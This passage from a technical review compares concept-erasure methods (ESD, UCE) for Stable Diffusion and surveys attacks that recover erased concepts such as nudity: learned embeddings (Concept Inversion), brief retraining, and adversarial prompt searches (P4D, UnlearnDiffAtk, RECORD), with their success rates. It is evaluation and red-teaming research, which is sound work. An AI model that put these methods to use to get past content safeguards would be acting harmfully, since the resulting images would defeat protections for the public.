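The columns of the result are the new outputs for the three words. "House" still gives $(0,1,0)$ and "bicycle" still gives $(0,0,1)$. "Church" now gives $(1/3, 2/3, 0)$, which is two thirds house and one third church.

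The remaining third is there because the first sum pulls the output towards "house", while the regulariser pulls it back towards "church" with half the weight. After a single edit, the share of the old output that remains is $\lambda/(s+\lambda)$, where $s$ is the squared length of the embedding. Here $s = 1$, so the share is $0.5/1.5$, or one third. At $s = 100$ it would be only about 0.5%. If a real model's embeddings are long, the share left for the listed word can be negligible, but it is never exactly zero.

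Words that are not on the list keep more of their original output. Suppose "cathedral" has the embedding $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$, which partly overlaps with "church". The edit changes its output from $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$ to $(0.2, 0.4, 0.8)$. This moves two thirds of the overlapping part to "house" but leaves the 0.8 unchanged, because no listed embedding uses that direction. If the unchanged part also helps the model draw a cathedral, the model can still use it after the edit. RECE, a later method that builds on UCE, applies further edits to embeddings that still bring the concept back.

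The edited layer can still produce the original output for "church": the input $(3, -2, 0)$ gives $3 \times (1/3, 2/3, 0) - 2 \times (0, 1, 0) = (1, 0, 0)$. There may be no word with that embedding, but the edit has only changed which input produces the old output. The layers that turn that output into a picture of a church are unchanged.

### Results on objects and nudity

To test object erasure, Gandikota and colleagues repeated the Imagenette test from the ESD paper, editing out one class at a time with no preservation list. The classifier recognised the erased class in 2.6% of images on average, against 12.6% for ESD-u. It recognised the other nine classes in 79.8% of images, compared with 63.2% for ESD-u and 78.2% for the unedited model.

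UCE did much better on the two classes that ESD-u had largely failed to erase. Recognition of churches fell to 8.4%, compared with 54.2% for ESD-u, and recognition of parachutes fell to 1.4%, compared with 23.8%. Recognition of five classes fell to zero. ESD-u was more thorough only for garbage trucks, at 10.4% compared with 14.8% for UCE. Erasing all ten classes in one edit left an average accuracy of 4.0%.

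The small rise in accuracy for the other classes probably doesn't mean that UCE improved the model. Gandikota and colleagues presumably copied the figures for ESD-u and the unedited model from the ESD paper, since they match to the last digit. Small differences in how they generated the new images could therefore account for the rise. The test also suits UCE particularly well, because the prompts ask for each object by name and the edit changes how the model responds to that name.

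The results for nudity are weaker. On the I2P prompts, UCE reduced the number of images that NudeNet flagged by 49%, while ESD-u reduced it by 64%. UCE performed about as well as ESD-x. Gandikota and colleagues attribute this to both methods editing the cross-attention layers.

Combining the nudity edit with edits that erased artists and debiased professions reduced nudity by 58%, more than the nudity edit did alone. The paper doesn't include an explanation for this. In another test, UCE removed more nudity than ESD-u when both methods erased a long list of unsafe concepts, including violence, hate and drug use.

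UCE also changed everyday pictures less than ESD did. Its score for visible difference from the original model's images was 0.12, against 0.18 for ESD-x and 0.23 for ESD-u. Its images matched their captions almost as well as the original model's. The CLIP score, which measures this match, was 31.32 for the original model, 31.26 for UCE, 30.81 for ESD-x and 30.45 for ESD-u.

The 64% for ESD-u comes from a test much like the one that gave 83% in the ESD paper. Both papers used the I2P prompts and NudeNet, and apparently the same strength, $\eta = 1$. The ESD paper specifies a guidance scale of 7.5 and nine exposed body parts, but the text of the UCE paper specifies neither, so a difference in one of these settings may have caused the unexplained gap. UCE's 49% is comparable only with the 64%, because both come from the same experiment.

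Measurements of UCE by other groups vary even more:

- *Receler* (2023) reports that UCE removed 75.9% of the nudity on I2P.
- *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model* (2025) reports a fall from 1,234 exposed body parts to 372, or 70%.
- *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) gives a fall from 209 to 71, or 66%. It leaves out armpits, feet and bellies, and counts a detection only if NudeNet's confidence is at least 0.75.
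- Novello and Tonello found nudity in 66.9% of images from SD 1.5 on the nudity prompts in I2P and in 39.4% after UCE, a fall of 41%.

The 49% in the UCE paper is therefore near the bottom of the range, so it doesn't seem exaggerated. The other papers all introduce rival methods, so there was no reason to tune UCE carefully, but that alone can't explain a range from 41% to 76%. Starting totals of 209 and 1,234 for the same unedited model suggest that the papers also count different things.

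### Erasing many artists at once

Gandikota and colleagues erased some of 1,000 artists in a single edit and put the rest on the preservation list. They then generated images from 30,000 everyday captions unrelated to these artists.

| Artists erased | FID (lower is better) | CLIP score (higher is better) | Visible change (0 = none) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.49 | 31.32 | – |
| 1 | 14.37 | 31.35 | 0.05 |
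| 10 | 15.56 | 31.48 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 15.10 | 31.22 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 15.09 | 30.08 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 72.40 | 21.06 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 85.48 | 16.79 | 0.47 |

Image quality holds up to about 100 erased artists and has collapsed by 500. The paper reports no results for everyday images between these two points, so the collapse could begin anywhere in that range. The images change well before their quality falls. With 100 artists erased, the visible change is 0.30, more than ESD-u causes when it erases nudity, but the images still look realistic and mostly match their captions. Once the edit erases more than 100 artists, it also begins to damage the styles of artists who were on neither list.

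Gandikota and colleagues suggest that a model needs a critical mass of artists to keep its general abilities, but the formula points to a simpler explanation. The test puts about 1,000 constraints on a matrix that can satisfy at most 768 independent ones exactly. When 990 of them require no change, the old matrix already meets nearly all of them. But when 500 names must all produce the same output as a generic word and another 500 must keep their original outputs, the constraints conflict, and the best compromise changes the output for almost any text.

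Erasing a few styles without affecting others also requires a long preservation list. In another test, Gandikota and colleagues erased ten artists and varied the number they preserved. The styles of artists on neither list stayed almost unchanged only when the preservation list had at least 500 names.

### Larger and newer models

UCE has been less effective on Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a larger model from 2023. When Novello and Tonello used it to erase Van Gogh's style, a classifier still recognised the style in 86% of the images. For nudity, the number of flagged images fell from 61 to 37. Giving the erasure more weight in the objective didn't improve the results.

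Novello and Tonello argue that SDXL's key and value matrices are so large (340 million weights, compared with 19 million in SD 1.5) that information about a concept is spread too widely across them for UCE to remove it. But the formula redirects a listed embedding equally well in every layer, whatever the size of the matrices. Another possible cause is that SDXL also sends a summary of the whole prompt into the network through a route that bypasses cross-attention, and UCE doesn't change that route.

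Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, tested UCE on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev. It worked well on objects. A classifier recognised the requested object in about 95% of the images from both models before the edit, and in 16% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 13% on FLUX after UCE had erased that object. Accuracy on other objects fell to 82% on both models, a greater loss than on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

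The published score for style removal can be misleading. Kumar and colleagues report that UCE removed the style in 67% of images from FLUX. But the classifier found the requested style in only 32% of images from the unedited model, so 68% would have counted as removals without any edit. By this measure, UCE had no effect on styles in FLUX, but in Stable Diffusion 3.5 it reduced the share of images with the requested style from 62% to 38%.

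On FLUX, the nudity edit cut detections on I2P by 71%, from 605 to 173, but it also worsened image quality, raising FID from 21.3 to 30.7. Some of the drop in detections may therefore come from images in which the detector could no longer make out a body.

Kumar and colleagues also removed up to ten styles one after another, as a company might if requests arrived over several months. UCE's combined score for removing the chosen styles and keeping everything else dropped sharply as the edits built up. It scored higher when it removed the same styles in one edit. Errors accumulate over a series of edits because each edit starts from the matrices the last one left. A developer who has kept the original weights can avoid this by solving the formula again for the whole list whenever a new request arrives, which takes less than a minute on SD 1.4.

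### What ESD and UCE change

ESD-u and UCE change separate parts of the model. UCE changes the keys and values that "nudity" produces and leaves the rest of the network as it was, while ESD-u keeps those keys and values but changes the layers that use the result. ESD-x overlaps with UCE because it also trains the cross-attention layers. One passage in the UCE paper mistakenly describes ESD-u as training only cross-attention, which is what ESD-x does, but a later passage gets it right.

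None of the three methods alters the text encoder, so every prompt has the same embeddings after the edit as before.

| | ESD-x | ESD-u | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights changed | Cross-attention layers | All other layers of the denoising network | Key and value matrices in the cross-attention layers |
| Rest of the denoising network | Unchanged | Unchanged, including keys and values | Unchanged |
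| Text encoder | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| How the weights change | 1,000 training steps | 1,000 training steps | One formula, no training |
| Target for the erased concept | A noise prediction that points away from it | A noise prediction that points away from it | The keys and values of another concept or of the empty prompt |
| Protection for other concepts | No explicit term | No explicit term | Preservation list and regulariser |

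## Recovering erased concepts with learned embeddings

ESD and UCE change how a model responds to a few chosen words and leave the text encoder unchanged. In the three-dimensional example of UCE, one unusual input still produced the old output for "church". In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) looked for such inputs in real models. They tested their attack, Concept Inversion, on seven erasure methods, which were, as far as they knew, all those published for Stable Diffusion by mid-September 2023.

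### What the attacker has and looks for

Pham and colleagues assume that the attacker has the erased model's weights, knows which method erased the concept, can find example pictures of it online, and has a fair amount of computing power. They do not let the attacker change the weights; otherwise, the obvious attack would be to retrain the model on pictures of the concept.

Concept Inversion adapts Textual Inversion, a technique for adding a personal subject, such as the user's dog, to an image generator. It leaves the erased model unchanged and searches for a vector to represent a new "word". The text encoder uses this vector where it would look up one for a real token. The search adjusts the vector until the model generates what is shown in example pictures of the concept. The new word can then replace the concept's name in an ordinary prompt.

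All 768 numbers in the vector can vary freely, so the vector need not match any word in the vocabulary. The search therefore covers far more possibilities than one limited to real tokens, but users can't type the result into a text box.

The standard search worked on the five methods that change the model's weights: ESD, UCE, Selective Amnesia, Forget-Me-Not and Ablating Concepts. The other two, negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion, steer the model during generation, so Pham and colleagues had to adapt the search to counteract that steering.

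### Results on objects

For each Imagenette class, Pham and colleagues generated 500 images from the object's name and 500 from the learned vector. The table shows how often the classifier recognised the object, averaged over the ten classes. The original SD 1.4 scored 77.9% when prompted with the names.

| Erasure method | Object's name (%) | Learned vector (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.2 | 60.1 |
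| UCE | 2.9 | 59.4 |
| Ablating Concepts | 0.04 | 45.5 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 3.9 | 44.6 |
| Selective Amnesia | 10.6 | 40.3 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion (medium) | 23.0 | 79.5 |
| Negative prompt | 28.6 | 76.2 |

Across all seven methods, the average rose from 9.9% to 57.9%. The text of the 2024 conference version of *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods* gives a larger rise, from 13.68% to 68.8%, but that average covers only the four methods in its main table.

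Pham and colleagues trained their own ESD models with the recommended settings, and erasure was more thorough than in the ESD paper. Erased churches scored 0.8%, compared with 54.2% in that paper. Neither paper explains the difference. The learned vector still raised the church score to 87.4%, above the original model's 79.6%.

Other classes came back less completely, and ESD and UCE did not always resist on the same ones:

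| Class | Original model, by name (%) | ESD, learned vector (%) | UCE, learned vector (%) | Safe Latent Diffusion, learned vector (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golf ball | 96.2 | 28.6 | 18.6 | 98.8 |
| English springer | 93.6 | 48.2 | 69.6 | 96.4 |
| Tench | 79.6 | 59.7 | 20.6 | 75.4 |

The last column serves as a baseline because Safe Latent Diffusion runs on the original weights. A learned vector can evidently depict golf balls and tench very well in an unedited model, so the low figures for UCE probably reflect real damage to those concepts. Some of the variation may still be luck, since the paper reports one figure per class and method, with no measure of how much repeated searches would differ.

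Forget-Me-Not resisted recovery completely for churches and English springers, and almost completely for chain saws. But Pham and colleagues found that in those cases the erased model was also bad at generating unrelated things.

### Results on nudity

For nudity, Pham and colleagues put a learned vector in front of each of the 4,703 I2P prompts and ran NudeNet on the images. They report an average of 99.75 detected body parts for the original model. Averaged over the seven erasure methods, the count was 26.2 after erasure and 170.9 after the attack.

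The paper doesn't specify what these figures average over. Its charts show eight kinds of body part, including feet, armpits and bellies, and eight times 99.75 is 798, almost the same as the 796 in the ESD paper. The figures are therefore probably averages per kind of body part.

The attack's figure can exceed the original model's even if the attack recovered no more than erasure had removed, because the learned vector adds a request for nudity to every prompt, including the many I2P prompts that don't contain one. A fairer comparison would put the same vector, or the word "nudity", in front of the prompts for the original model, but the paper doesn't include this comparison.

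The results also varied widely around the average. According to the 2024 version, detections rose from 12.5 to 252.6 for Ablating Concepts and from 1.9 to 52.1 for Forget-Me-Not, but only from 2.5 to 5 for Selective Amnesia. By subtraction, average detections for the other four methods, including ESD and UCE, rose from about 42 to about 222. Pham and colleagues write that all seven methods "can be fully circumvented", but they concede in an appendix that the attack was not effective at recovering nudity from Selective Amnesia. That model, too, had become worse at unrelated concepts.

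In *TINA+*, another group (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the attack on ESD and reported that Concept Inversion succeeded in 74.65% of cases for nudity and 40% for tench. Against STEREO, a 2025 erasure method designed to resist such attacks, it succeeded in only 16.9% of cases for nudity and 2% for tench.

### Erasure as an input filter

Pham and colleagues suggest that the erasure methods work as a kind of input filter: they stop the model from responding to the concept's name and similar phrases, while other inputs still lead to the concept. In terms of probability, the methods lower $P_\theta(x \mid y)$, the chance of producing an image $x$ of the concept from an input $y$, for only certain inputs. The overall chance of producing that image is

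$$P_\theta(x) = \sum_y P_\theta(x \mid y)\,P(y)$$

where $P(y)$ is how often each input occurs. ESD aims at the left-hand side but trains the response to only one $y$.

Pham and colleagues say that a more robust method might minimise $P_\theta(x)$ directly, if it could be calculated. Even that might not stop their attack, because a vector that corresponds to no word has a $P(y)$ of practically zero under any realistic distribution of prompts, so it would contribute almost nothing to the sum. They also propose adding adversarial inputs to the training, which deals with the problem more directly.

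Their main supporting evidence is that vectors learned on erased models also work on the original SD 1.4. They show this for Van Gogh's style, with vectors learned on models treated with ESD, Forget-Me-Not, Selective Amnesia and Safe Latent Diffusion. The simplest explanation is that the original model already mapped these vectors to the style and that the erasure did not change this mapping.

In 2023 Pham and colleagues took the result to mean that erasure remaps a concept to a new place among the input vectors. That doesn't fit the result well, because a vector for the new place shouldn't produce the concept in a model from which it was never erased. In the results section of the 2024 version, they drop this reading and say that the methods suppress the concept when the input is its name. The evidence for both readings is thin, consisting of a few sample pictures of one style with no success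 rate.

*Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors* (2024) compares the vector for Van Gogh's name with 50 vectors learned for his style through ordinary Textual Inversion. The similarities centred on zero, as expected for vectors pointing in random directions. An edit aimed at the name and its neighbours could easily miss the learned vectors, which helps explain why blocking a name leaves other ways to produce the style. However, the comparison covers only the text encoder's inputs, and the encoder may turn quite different inputs into similar outputs.

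The word "filter" fits UCE, which amounts to one fixed transformation of the text embeddings, better than it fits ESD-u, which adds no such step in front of the model. The poor recovery of golf balls also suggests that both edits sometimes do more than block a name. *Rethinking the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure and a New Method* (2025) more loosely describes erasure as the developer deliberately misaligning the model so that it doesn't draw a concept that remains in its weights.

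### Could the search have taught the model something new?

People use Textual Inversion to add subjects that a model has no name for, so a recovered church might come more from the example pictures than from anything left in the erased model. If so, the attack would work even on a model that had never been trained on images of churches, and we would learn nothing about erasure from it. Pham and colleagues checked this with two experiments on models with no concepts erased.

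In the first experiment, they used Textual Inversion to try to learn vectors for four film characters in SD 1.4. Searching LAION-5B, they found many copies of pictures of Sonic and Miles Morales, few of Gwen Stacy, and none of Spider-Man 2099, whose film came out after the dataset was collected. Textual Inversion worked much worse for Gwen Stacy and Spider-Man 2099. In the second experiment, they trained two small models on handwritten digits, one with all ten digits and one without zeros. The learned vector for zero worked worse in the model trained without zeros.

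Both results suggest that the attack recovers the erased concept rather than teaching the model a new one, but neither is conclusive. The paper presents them as sample pictures without scores, and "worse" could include partial success. A model that can draw walls, towers and crosses might combine them into a passable church without having kept a concept of churches. A stricter control would run the attack on a full-sized model trained on data without churches, but this would require training Stable Diffusion again.

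The vectors' behavior is perhaps better evidence. A learned vector contains only 768 numbers, and the same vector has to produce the object from new random noise for each image. Pham and colleagues also combined learned vectors with other words to place a subject in new scenes, and the erased models did this about as well as the original. A vector that merely stored the example pictures would be very unlikely to work in these ways.

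The objection is much more damaging to attacks that search for a special starting noise. *TINA* (2026) describes one that finds noise from which an erased model reproduces a given picture, and calls success "definitive proof" that the visual knowledge persists. In the follow-up, Xiang and colleagues found that even an untrained network with random weights could reproduce a recognisable version of the picture. The starting noise contains 16,384 numbers, as many as the compressed picture, so it can carry much of the picture into the model, while a single word vector can carry far less.

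### Which attackers erasure could stop

Concept Inversion assumes an attacker who can read every weight but not change any, although anyone who downloads a model can change its weights. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) removed this restriction and briefly retrained erased copies of SD 1.4 with DreamBooth, a common personalisation tool that trains a model on a few example pictures. Recognition of the ten Imagenette objects rose from 0.48% to 46.98% for ESD and from 11.24% to 58.25% for UCE, compared with 74.88% for the original model. Retraining took about four minutes on a single graphics card for the cassette player, the only case they timed.

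DreamBooth can also add subjects that a model was never trained on, so these figures measure how easily it can restore an erased concept, not whether the concept remained in the model after erasure.

Liu and Zhang's second approach, which runs ESD's training in reverse, restored objects to 76.68% for ESD and 48.80% for UCE. They say the training signal comes from the erased model, but that seems inconsistent with how ESD works. After ESD, adding the word "church" moves the noise prediction away from churches, so amplifying that effect should strengthen the erasure. The signal may have come from the original model instead, but an attacker who has that model doesn't need to restore the concept in the erased one.

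The easiest way to generate an erased concept with SD 1.4 is to download the unedited weights, so these attacks don't give anyone pictures they couldn't already get. The attacks are useful for testing the erasure methods. Erasure could keep a concept from people who have the edited weights only if the developer never released the unedited version, and even then a few minutes of retraining might bring it back.

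*Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) warns that erased concepts can also return when someone fine-tunes the model without meaning to recover them, even on unrelated images.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters because they have different attackers in mind. Gandikota and colleagues claimed that ESD would hold against a user with the weights, and by that standard Concept Inversion refutes them. Pham and colleagues concede the "limited practicality" of their attack and present it mainly as a way to learn what erasure does. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) considers both an outsider without access to the model and an attacker who knows the weights and the erasure procedure. It includes the second on the grounds that weights can get out through deliberate release, reverse engineering, a break-in or an insider.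 But someone who obtained the weights in one of these ways could also retrain the model, which is a harder test of erasure than searching for prompts.

Erasure is more useful when a company keeps the weights and serves images through a website, as in the setting *Rethinking the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure and a New Method* describes. A user who can only type words can't insert a learned vector, retrain the model or go back to the unedited version. Pham and colleagues confirm that all seven methods work against prompts that name the concept, and ESD and UCE also reduce nudity in images whose prompts don't ask for it. The main remaining risk is an adversarial prompt made of ordinary tokens, which a user can type.

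A website that lets customers personalise the model loses some of this protection because, as Liu and Zhang point out, the tools for teaching a model a new subject can also reinstate an erased one. Its operator would have to check the pictures that customers upload for training, and erasure was supposed to make that kind of separate filter unnecessary.

Chinmay Hegde, one of Pham's co-authors, drew a broader conclusion in a 2024 announcement from NYU Tandon, the engineering school where the team works. He said that making these models safe requires changing the training itself, because it is "virtually impossible" to remove a concept fully once a model has learned it. The experiments support only the narrower claim that seven methods available in 2023 left most concepts recoverable. STEREO, a later method, resisted this particular attack much better. Changing the training data does not always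 work either, as the nudity that remained in SD 2.0 shows.

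## Recovering erased concepts with ordinary tokens

A search can improve a learned vector in tiny steps, because each of its 768 numbers can take any value. When the prompt must consist of real tokens, the smallest possible step is to replace one token with another, which may change the image completely. The text encoder in SD 1.4 has a vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens, so there are around $10^{47}$ possible ten-token prompts.

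If the search succeeds, anyone can paste the prompt into a website, which makes it a much more realistic threat than a learned vector. A successful prompt is also better evidence that the model could still generate the concept, because ten tokens hold at most about 20 bytes of information, far too little to encode a picture of a church.

### Three searches and what guides them

Two groups developed such searches at about the same time in 2023. Chin and colleagues built P4D (Prompting4Debugging), and *To Generate or Not?* by Zhang, Jia and colleagues introduced UnlearnDiffAtk. A third search, RECORD, comes from *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* by Beerens, Richardson and colleagues (2025). All three are white-box because they compute gradients through the erased model. For this reason, *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (2026) groups P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk with learned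 embeddings and separates them from attacks that only query the model.

P4D also needs the original, unerased model. It searches for a prompt that makes the erased model's noise prediction match the original model's prediction for a request that produces the concept.

UnlearnDiffAtk needs a picture of the concept instead of a second model. It searches for a prompt that helps the erased model predict the noise added to that picture, since a diffusion model usually does this better when the prompt describes what the picture shows. In most experiments, the pictures came from SD 1.4, the model that ESD had edited. Pictures from SD 2.1 worked almost as well against ESD. The success rate was 73.9% instead of 76.1% for nudity, and 60% with either source for churches.

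RECORD's signal is the gradient of a loss on the erased model, which it uses to choose among real tokens.

P4D requires the original model, so an outsider has little reason to use P4D when they could use that model directly. Chin and colleagues intend it for developers, who have both the original and erased models and want to find failures before release. An outsider would benefit only if the prompts also worked on models whose weights are secret, and Chin and colleagues also tested whether they do.

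### P4D against ESD

Chin and colleagues kept only prompts that ESD handled safely without an attack, so the failure rate before any attack is zero. They compared two variants of P4D with much cruder changes to the prompt. One variant generates a new prompt from scratch, and the other inserts tokens into the original prompt. The table shows the percentage of prompts for which at least one of three images contained the erased concept.

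| Prompt given to the ESD model | Nudity (361 prompts) | Cars (91) | French horns (200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens alone | 1.0 | 4.7 | 0.5 |
| Original with its words shuffled | 11.4 | 22.5 | 14.7 |
| Original with random tokens inserted | 14.1 | 22.7 | 18.9 |
| P4D, written from scratch | 50.7 | 40.4 | 62.6 |
| P4D, tokens inserted into the original | 47.2 | 34.9 | 29.5 |
| P4D, both variants pooled | 66.6 | 56.6 | 72.7 |

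The pooled figures count a prompt as a failure of ESD if either variant of the attack succeeded, so the attack gets two attempts while each random baseline gets one. Comparing only insertions still shows a large difference for nudity, which returned for 47.2% of prompts with tokens chosen by P4D and 14.1% with random tokens. The difference is much smaller for French horns, 29.5% against 18.9%, and most of the pooled success there comes from prompts written from scratch.

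In one of the random baselines, shuffling the words of a supposedly safe prompt was enough to bring back a car more than a fifth of the time, so ESD had apparently handled some of these prompts safely by luck. Each image starts from random noise, and *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) points out that a prompt that appears safe in one test may reproduce the erased concept from another ordinary starting noise, with no attack. Chin and colleagues' starting point of zero therefore exaggerates how safe the prompts were, and a fair estimate of what the search adds has to subtract something like the random baseline.

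The French horn result is also narrow, because all 200 prompts use the same sentence. The original test set repeated that sentence ten times with different starting noise, and Chin and colleagues extended it by adding more starting noises. The 72.7% result shows that P4D can usually find a way around ESD for that sentence, but it is little evidence of how the result would vary with other requests for a French horn.

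Chin and colleagues suggest that ESD may have learned only to disconnect certain words from the unwanted images, which would leave it open to optimised prompts. This agrees with what Pham and colleagues concluded from learned vectors. Of the four safety mechanisms Chin and colleagues tested on nudity, ESD offered the best protection before the attack but had the highest failure rate after it.

### UnlearnDiffAtk and RECORD

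Zhang and colleagues kept the prompts that already defeated the erased model and reported the success rate with and without an attack. Of 142 nudity prompts from I2P, ESD failed on 29 (20.4%) without an attack, 99 (69.7%) with P4D and 108 (76.1%) with UnlearnDiffAtk.

Leaving out the 29 prompts that needed no attack converts these figures to Chin and colleagues' measure. Of the other 113 prompts, UnlearnDiffAtk defeated ESD on 79 (70%) and P4D defeated it on 70 (62%). The two papers used different prompts and counting rules, so the match with P4D's pooled 66.6% is partly coincidence, but both found that a search for adversarial prompts defeats ESD on most of the nudity prompts that ESD would otherwise block.

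For objects, Zhang and colleagues used 50 prompts per class, written by a language model, and checked that the unedited model drew the object for them. The rates for ESD were:

| Erased object | No attack (%) | P4D (%) | UnlearnDiffAtk (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 14 | 56 | 60 |
| Parachute | 4 | 48 | 54 |
| Tench | 2 | 28 | 36 |
| Garbage truck | 2 | 20 | 24 |

UnlearnDiffAtk is ahead in every row, but by at most four prompts in 50. Its clearer advantage is speed, since it took 26 minutes per prompt on a workstation graphics card for the nudity and other unsafe prompts, while P4D took 35. Success rates vary more between objects than between attacks. Churches and parachutes, the two classes that ESD erased least completely in its original paper, were also the easiest to recover. Forget-Me-Not resisted attack far less well than ESD, and UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on at least 96% of prompts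 for each of the four objects.

Zhang and colleagues attacked UCE only on Van Gogh's style, not on nudity or objects, because they could not reproduce its published results on nudity. UCE had not erased the style well either. Even without an attack, 62% of the prompts still produced an image that a classifier assigned to Van Gogh. UnlearnDiffAtk raised this to 94% and P4D to 98%.

Other researchers also had trouble removing nudity with UCE. The *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024) found nudity in 51.5% of images from the original model and 51.4% after UCE, compared with 22.2% after ESD. But several groups have measured reductions of 41% to 76% with UCE, so they were evidently not all using the same edit. The result depends on which words the developer chooses to edit and what replaces them, and results tables that list "UCE" seldom specify either.

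Beerens and colleagues report that RECORD raised the success rate on nudity in ESD from 49.2% without an attack to 70.6%. They also tested ESD on three objects. For UCE, they used ordinary tokens only on style, where RECORD raised the rate from 52.8% to 97.6%. Their attack on nudity in UCE used free embeddings, which a user can't type.

RECORD raises ESD's failure rate on nudity by 21 percentage points, while UnlearnDiffAtk raised it by 56 in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. The baselines are too different for this to show that RECORD is the weaker search. When Beerens and colleagues ran P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk in their own setting, both did worse on ESD than the unaltered prompts. Both searches therefore failed, and their scores don't measure the model's safety. One possible cause is the starting noise. Zhang and colleagues tested each prompt with the noise that came with it in the dataset,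 and a prompt that works with one starting noise may not work with others.

Later measurements of UnlearnDiffAtk on ESD mostly agree with the first. *Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process* (2025) reports 73.7% for nudity. *Concept Acupuncturist* (October 2026) still used UnlearnDiffAtk prompts as one of its tests, and found ESD and UCE less robust on nudity than three newer erasure methods.

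### Defences that only hamper the search

P4D's results on other safety mechanisms show how a defence can look stronger than it is. Chin and colleagues attacked Safe Latent Diffusion and negative prompts, which steer the image as it forms. They first ran the search with the steering switched on. Then they switched it off for the search and back on to test the prompts. These are the results for prompts written from scratch:

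| Safety mechanism | Steering on during the search (%) | Steering off during the search (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion (maximum) | 25.7 | 41.0 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion (strong) | 34.0 | 50.3 |
| Negative prompt | 25.4 | 27.9 |

The model under test was the same in both columns, so the additional prompts would have defeated it all along, and the steering only made them harder to find. Chin and colleagues call this "information obfuscation" and compare it to obfuscated gradients in image classifier research, where some defences appeared robust only because they gave the attacker's search a poor signal. The effect was less consistent for prompts with inserted tokens, where the failure rate rose from 20.4% to 32.5% for the negative prompt but by less than half a percentage point for Safe Latent Diffusion at its maximum setting.

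ESD's 50.7% looked much worse than the 34.0% for the strong version of Safe Latent Diffusion, but the two are practically equal when the search runs without the steering.

ESD and UCE have no steering to switch off, so Chin and colleagues could not repeat the experiment on them. Other evidence indicates that searches miss prompts that would defeat ESD. Every sequence of real tokens is also a sequence of vectors, so the best free vectors must work at least as well as the best tokens. Yet P4D brought nudity back for at most 27.7% of the prompts when Chin and colleagues let it use free vectors, compared with about half when they restricted it to tokens, so the free-vector search must have missed better vectors. Three token searches with prompts of different lengths each defeated ESD on 51% to 59% of the nudity prompts, and pooling their results raised this to 77.9%.

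A successful prompt proves that the erased model can still produce the concept, but a failed search does not prove that it cannot, because a different program, another signal or more computation might have found such a prompt. The measured success rate is therefore a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, and nobody knows how far it is below the true rate.

AdvUnlearn, a method from *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2024), modifies the text encoder. Beerens and colleagues found that it resists P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk far better than it resists RECORD, so testing it only with those two older searches would overstate its robustness.

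The gap can be larger still between tokens and learned vectors. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* tested nudity in several models with both UnlearnDiffAtk and Pham and colleagues' Concept Inversion:

| Model | UnlearnDiffAtk (%) | Learned vector (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited SD 1.4 | 39.5 | 56.8 |
| ESD | 3.7 | 53.4 |
| UCE | 3.7 | 44.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.2 | 65.5 |

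ESD and UCE almost eliminate nudity in the first column, but the second column shows that ESD can still produce it almost as often as the original model, and UCE about four fifths as often. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) describes the same pattern, in which erased models suppress a concept for simple text prompts but not for learned embeddings.

The 3.7% for ESD is also far below the 70% to 76% that other papers report for the same attack. Strict rules for counting nudity explain some of this gap, since even the unedited model reaches only 39.5%, but they can't explain why ESD's rate is less than a tenth of the unedited model's. The paper may have used a stronger version of ESD or a weaker run of the attack. Read alone, this table and Zhang and colleagues' table would lead to opposite views of ESD.

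A model can also resist an attack because the erasure has ruined it. *Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process* reports that UnlearnDiffAtk has success rates of 4.2% and 5.3% against two other erasure methods, SalUn and ANT. It attributes these low rates to severe over-erasure and collapse of the models, and leaves both methods out of its robustness comparison. Attack success rates should therefore be reported with a measure of image quality.

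### ESD and UCE on the same concepts

Few papers attack ESD and UCE with the same token searches on nudity and objects. *Beyond Text Prompts* does so on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a close relative of version 1.4, for guns, churches, tench and nudity. Its figures, in per cent, are:

| Erased concept | ESD, no attack | ESD, UnlearnDiffAtk | ESD, P4D | UCE, no attack | UCE, UnlearnDiffAtk | UCE, P4D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
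| Gun | 2 | 20 | 47 | 8 | 36 | 8 |
| Church | 44 | 76 | 88 | 28 | 86 | 90 |
| Tench | 10 | 64 | 56 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Nudity | 37 | 71 | 85 | 56 | 90 | 90 |

For guns, the two attacks rank the methods in opposite orders. ESD looks safer under UnlearnDiffAtk, at 20% compared with 36% for UCE, while UCE looks much safer under P4D, at 8% compared with 47% for ESD. The 16-point gap under UnlearnDiffAtk could be chance, but the 39-point gap under P4D is too large for that. Nearly all the object figures in the paper are multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 prompts per object, and a 16-point difference is not very unusual with so few prompts.

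UCE's 8% under P4D probably reflects a failed search. The rate was also 8% without any attack, and UnlearnDiffAtk reached 36% on the same model. P4D also left Forget-Me-Not's rate for guns at 26%, while UnlearnDiffAtk raised it to 64%. P4D can work against UCE, though, since it recovered churches 90% of the time.

An attacker can try both searches and keep whichever works, so the higher of the two success rates better reflects the risk. By that measure, UCE resisted attacks much better than ESD for tench (20% against 64%) and perhaps somewhat better for guns (36% against 47%). Neither method offered much protection for churches or nudity. These rates still understate the risk if the two attacks succeeded on different prompts, but the paper doesn't report how often at least one succeeded.

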